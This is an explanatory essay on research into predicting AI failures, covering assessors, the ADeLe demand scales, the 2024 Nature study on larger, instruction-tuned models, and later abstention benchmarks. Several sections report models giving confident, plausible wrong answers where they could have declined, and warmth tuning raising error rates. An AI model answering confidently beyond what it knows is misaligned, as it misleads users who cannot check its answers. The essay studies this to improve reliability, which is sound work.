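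The authors put predictability ahead of performance. They argue that nobody can fully verify a general-purpose system, because there is no complete specification of what it should do. It also does not need to work everywhere, since a car that fails in fog can be useful if its owner knows that it does. They add that several other goals depend on prediction, including human oversight. A court, for example, may need to know whether a harm was foreseeable before it can assign liability.

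This is a good case for measuring predictability, but a weaker one for ranking it above performance. The authors concede that "a model that always fails is fully predictable", so they propose looking for the best trade-off between the two. In a competition where AI agents solved tasks designed for animals, for example, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, and the authors suggest that some users might reasonably prefer Juohmaru. Whether they should depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether they have an alternative when the system declines a task.

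### Predictable harm and unfamiliar tasks

A system can also be predictable and harmful. The paper's answer is to treat safety as one of the things to predict, so an operator can refuse to run the system whenever the estimated chance of harm is too high. This works if the operator wants to prevent the harm and has a measure that captures it. A bank may be able to predict that its classifier will wrongly reject applicants from one district and use it anyway. The rejected applicants gain nothing from the prediction unless they or a regulator can act on it. The paper lists responsibility for failed predictions as an open question.

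A more technical objection is that predictors may fail on new kinds of task, which is where users need them most. The assessor for data wrangling checked for digits and @ signs, which would be little help in predicting whether GPT-3 could summarise a contract. Later assessors used more general descriptions of the text. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark that measures how predictable language models' scores are, includes as baselines 12 such assessors for each of 41 models.

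*100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes a way to predict a new model's results by testing it on a small set of reference instances and using other models' past results. The predictive power of every assessor in the study "declines significantly" when the new instances come from a different distribution. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* had already mentioned the alternative of describing each task by the abilities it demands and comparing these with the system's abilities.

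### ADeLe

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is the most developed version of that idea. It is the work of Ferri's colleagues. *Nature* published the ADeLe paper in April 2026. The page for Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* programme lists 26 authors, including Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, but not Ferri.

In the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate every question on 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away may be at level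 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Rating thousands of questions by hand would be slow, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, use the written scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings correlated well with ratings agreed on by five people (0.86 on average).

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To find it, the researchers keep only the questions where no other demand is higher, work out the success rate at each level and fit a curve. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and an average accuracy of 62% on those questions. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

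Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. To predict more accurately, the researchers train an assessor for each model on the 18 ratings plus a nineteenth number for how hard the answer is to guess. This number is 75% for a question with four options.

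They compared these assessors with others that used embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text) or a fine-tuned language model. On familiar tasks, the ADeLe assessors were about as good as the best of the others at separating successes from failures, and their probabilities were considerably more accurate. On new tasks and new benchmarks, they were substantially better overall, which is the best answer so far to the objection about unfamiliar tasks. They probably did better there because "needs level 4 logical reasoning" means the same thing in a law exam as in a puzzle, even if the wording is completely different.

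The method still depends on the questions used to train the assessor. Zhou and colleagues warn that predictions could suffer if a model's abilities are far above or below what those questions demand. A very strong model, for example, may fail so rarely that the assessor has few failures to learn from. The first version also covers only text, and most of its benchmarks don't require spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds. It is therefore of little use for predicting how a model will behave when controlling a robot or in a long conversation with someone in distress.

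An ability score of 4.3 means that a system has an even chance of failing a task at that level, which is far too high a risk for most uses where mistakes are dangerous. A system may also behave badly while doing a task it is able to do well. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses this second problem by using ADeLe's demand ratings to study propensities, or what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do.

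## Whether larger language models became less reliable

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is Ferri's most widely reported paper. It studied whether people's own sense of which questions are hard is enough to predict when a chatbot will fail, and concluded that it is not. Most chatbot users have only that sense to rely on, whereas an assessor predicts failures from thousands of past results.

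The paper begins with the example of addition. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and people began to trust them with arithmetic. But such a model might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong and still answer correctly if the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Later models are far more accurate, but someone who has seen one add 50-digit numbers has little reason to check a four-digit sum.

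### How the study worked

The researchers tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific collaboration. Seventeen were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. The other fifteen were "shaped-up" models, which their developers had tuned further to follow instructions or give answers that people rated highly. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in both forms, so the researchers could separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size.

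| Benchmark | Questions | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a set distance of another | How little known the city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
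| Text transformations | 730 | Reformat or edit a text | Length of the texts and amount of change |

Some of the text transformations came from the data wrangling problems that Ferri and his colleagues had given to GPT-3. Others imitated office work, such as moving the times in a conference programme.

The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings, taken from or based on textbooks, exams and the internet. This produced about 4.2 million responses, too many to mark by hand, so they wrote rules to sort them into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant response gives no answer, and may be a refusal, an evasion or irrelevant text.

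They also ran two studies with people recruited online. In the first, participants attempted questions and judged how hard they were. The researchers used these judgements to put all five benchmarks on one scale from 0 to 100, where the score estimates how likely people think an average person is to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18 and unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50. In the second study, participants judged whether models' responses were correct.

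### Easy questions and hard ones

Difficulty concordance measures the degree to which a model's failures are confined to the questions people find hard. Suppose two models each get half of a test right. One solves every question in the easier half and none in the harder half, so its concordance is perfect. The other solves 60% of the easier half and 40% of the harder half. Both do worse on harder questions, but only the first model's users can rely on its answers to the easier ones without checking them.

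Nearly all the models in the study resembled the second one. Their accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide, but they still made mistakes on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level, after adjusting the science scores for lucky guesses. The one clear exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

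On average, the shaped-up models had lower concordance than the raw ones for correct answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers were aiming for high benchmark scores, and a hard question adds as much to a score as an easy one. Training data had also come to include more difficult material.

The easiest questions were not equally easy on every benchmark. A question about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scored 92 for difficulty, and the authors acknowledge that values were high on some benchmarks because the public could not answer many of the questions. A mistake on one of the easiest geography questions is therefore less surprising than a mistake on a three-letter anagram.

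### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model tuned on human feedback. It rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. Some of the responses that replaced avoidance were correct, but many were plausible and wrong. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, though less.

An invented example shows how a model can become more accurate and more error-prone at once. Models A and B each answer 100 questions:

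| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Share of non-correct responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 10/60 = 17% |
| Model B | 70 | 2 | 28 | 28/30 = 93% |

The authors call the measure in the last column ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Which model is more useful again depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, A scores 30 and B scores 42. If a wrong answer loses three points, A scores 10 and B scores −14.

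In the real data, this share rose with the computing power used in training. Among raw models, the share of all responses that were wrong also rose considerably. The shaped-up models avoided answering much less often than the raw ones and were wrong much more often. The models also did not reliably avoid harder questions, so users could not expect a refusal instead of a mistake at any level of difficulty.

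Most of the raw models' avoidance was text that did not amount to an answer, so the fall in avoidance mainly removed failures that users could easily see. Desmarais wrote in a Euronews report, *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, that earlier models would say they could not find an answer or needed more information, but the shaped-up models were more likely to explain that they did not know. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, although such explanations were too rare to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

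### Rewording the question

Prompting stability is the chance that a response stays in the same category, such as correct, when the user rewords the question. It is scaled so that a model scores 100 if rewording never changes the category, and 0 if the result with one wording doesn't help predict the result with another.

The newer models were less sensitive to how questions were worded. The raw models were very sensitive to wording, even in addition, where the question is hardly ambiguous. Tuning made the models steadier, but their answers to some questions at every level of difficulty still depended on the wording. Some wordings also worked unusually well on hard questions and badly on easy ones.

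Ferri commented on this last result in *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), the Universitat Politècnica de València's press release for the paper. He said that "users can be influenced by prompts that work well in complex tasks" while getting wrong answers in simple ones. For example, someone who tests a prompt on a few difficult cases may assume that it is reliable on routine ones.

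Ferri has no other known public statement on the risks of AI, and none on its regulation. In a 2025 invited talk, *Restoring What the Flood Took*, Ferri discussed using AI to repair photographs damaged in the Valencian floods of October 2024. The system finds the damaged areas and fills them with generated image content, with a separate component to keep faces recognisable.

### Whether people notice the mistakes

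In the second human study, participants could mark a response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or say they were unsure. They typically marked 10% to 40% of wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*. The rate was low enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check by comparing letters. Participants could recognise that a question was hard, but this did not make them reject more answers.

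Hernández-Orallo concluded that "humans are not able to supervise these models". That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the participants did not accept most of the wrong answers, and few were experts. A chemist checking a chemistry answer would probably do better. But many people ask chatbots about things they do not know, much like the participants.

Ferri and his co-authors propose collecting more data on what people find difficult and which mistakes they miss, then using it in training. They also suggest that models for medicine and other critical fields should be able to decline a question or work alongside a separate AI supervisor. Hernández-Orallo told the press that the simplest version is to set a threshold and have the chatbot say "I don't know" when a question is too challenging. Engadget doubted that companies would do this, because a chatbot that often admits ignorance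 looks less impressive than its rivals.

### What "less reliable" means

By 2023 the newer models gave more correct answers than the raw ones, but they also gave more wrong answers, and their mistakes were no easier to predict. Whether they had become less reliable depends on which of these matters most. Zhou and colleagues call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and adapt to.

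A programmer who can test each answer in seconds might reasonably prefer the most accurate model, even if its failures are odd. The paper's definition of reliability is more useful when checking is slow or mistakes are dangerous. One text task in the study was to extract an alphabetical list of a patient's prescribed drugs from a long medical history that also mentioned drugs the patient must not take. A nurse using the model would need to know whether it tends to get this kind of task wrong.

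Four Spanish academics outside the project commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper rigorous, but noted that the participants were not experts. Teodoro Calonge of the University of Valladolid said it confirmed what he had already suspected.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objected that anagrams, sums and geography are particularly hard for language models, and that few people use the models for such tasks. This is a fair criticism of the averages, which give these three benchmarks most of the weight. It weakens the argument about foreseeable errors less, because an ordinary user has no way of knowing that a short anagram is hard for a program that can write an essay.

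The most serious objection was that the models were out of date. Pablo Haya of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He expected the results to carry over to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which used a similar approach, but not to OpenAI's o1, which works through a chain of reasoning before it answers. Haya tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview by hand and saw a significant improvement where GPT-4 had failed.

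The paper lists among its limitations that it did not include reasoning models or models that can use tools such as a calculator. The researchers nevertheless said in the press release that the same problems remained in o1 and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave dozens of examples. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", but answered "mummy" instead of "yummy" for "myyum". On some of the hardest questions, the o1 models worked for more than 100 seconds before giving a wrong answer.

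The authors describe these examples as anecdotal and chose them to show that the failures still happened. Haya tried only the questions printed in the paper, so neither test measures how common such failures were.

### Later tests of abstention

By late 2025 there was much better evidence on whether models admit ignorance. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong. This nearly matches the measure in the *Nature* paper, except that *AA-Omniscience* puts partly correct answers in a separate category. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

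| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered equally many questions correctly but differed by ten percentage points in how often they were wrong. Only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate stayed at 88%. The 2024 finding therefore still held for several leading models, even though this test, unlike the *Nature* study, instructed them to answer only if they were confident.

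By late 2026, this no longer held for the best models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it did not get right, and Gemini 4 Carbon to 11%. Carbon also had the highest net score, 54, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its two figures imply that it answered about 59% of all the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. A model can evidently answer many questions correctly and still decline most of the others, at least when the user asks it to.

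Recognising that a question has no answer is a somewhat different skill. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers 20 models and 20 sets of unanswerable questions. According to *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), they found that training models to reason made abstention 24% worse on average, which counts against the hope that reasoning would solve the problem by itself. *Solving versus Verifying* studies tax questions that contain contradictions. Its remedy, which resembles the external supervisor that Ferri and his co-authors had suggested, is a second query that checks the question for contradictions. If it finds one, the system abstains regardless of the first answer. This restored abstention in 70% to 83% of cases and lowered accuracy on sound questions by at most 5.1 percentage points.

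Newer models can do well on such problems without a second check, though not always consistently. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) covers 30 engineering problems, each in a solvable version and a flawed one. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 rejected 28, 29 and 28 of the flawed versions in three runs, and the company's Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29.

### Size, tuning and wording

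The title of the *Nature* paper links unreliability to size and tuning, and later work gives some support to both. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that larger models started their responses with better knowledge but then accumulated mistakes faster. Those models had up to 14 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the largest GPT-3 model, so the result may not apply to the leading systems.

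The effect of tuning depends on what it rewards. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers tuned several models to sound warmer and then asked them factual and medical questions. The chance of a wrong answer rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini 4 models show that more capable models need not make confident errors more often. The title of Ferri's paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, is therefore better read as a description of the models of 2020 to 2023 than as a general law.

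The 2024 finding that models are sensitive to wording has held up better. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares how often models follow an instruction with how often they also follow slightly different versions of it. On one type of instruction, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller Chinese model, fell from 83% to 40%. Stronger models are less sensitive to rewording, as they were in 2024, but users still cannot assume that a small change is harmless.

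### Easy questions in current models

These later tests do not sort questions by how hard people find them, so it is harder to tell whether the strongest models now have a safe range of easy questions. One result on the engineering problems hints that they might. In one tier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 of the solvable problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them every time. But a model that fails one problem in ten would still have about a 7% chance of solving 25 out of 25, so a perfect score on so few problems does not establish a safe range.

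Failures are now easier to foresee with ADeLe, which correctly predicts whether a model will succeed on a new task about 90% of the time, according to VRAIN's *Newsletter May 2026* (2026). Chatbot users still have to guess whether a model will answer correctly, and the 2024 study remains the most direct evidence of how often they guess wrong.
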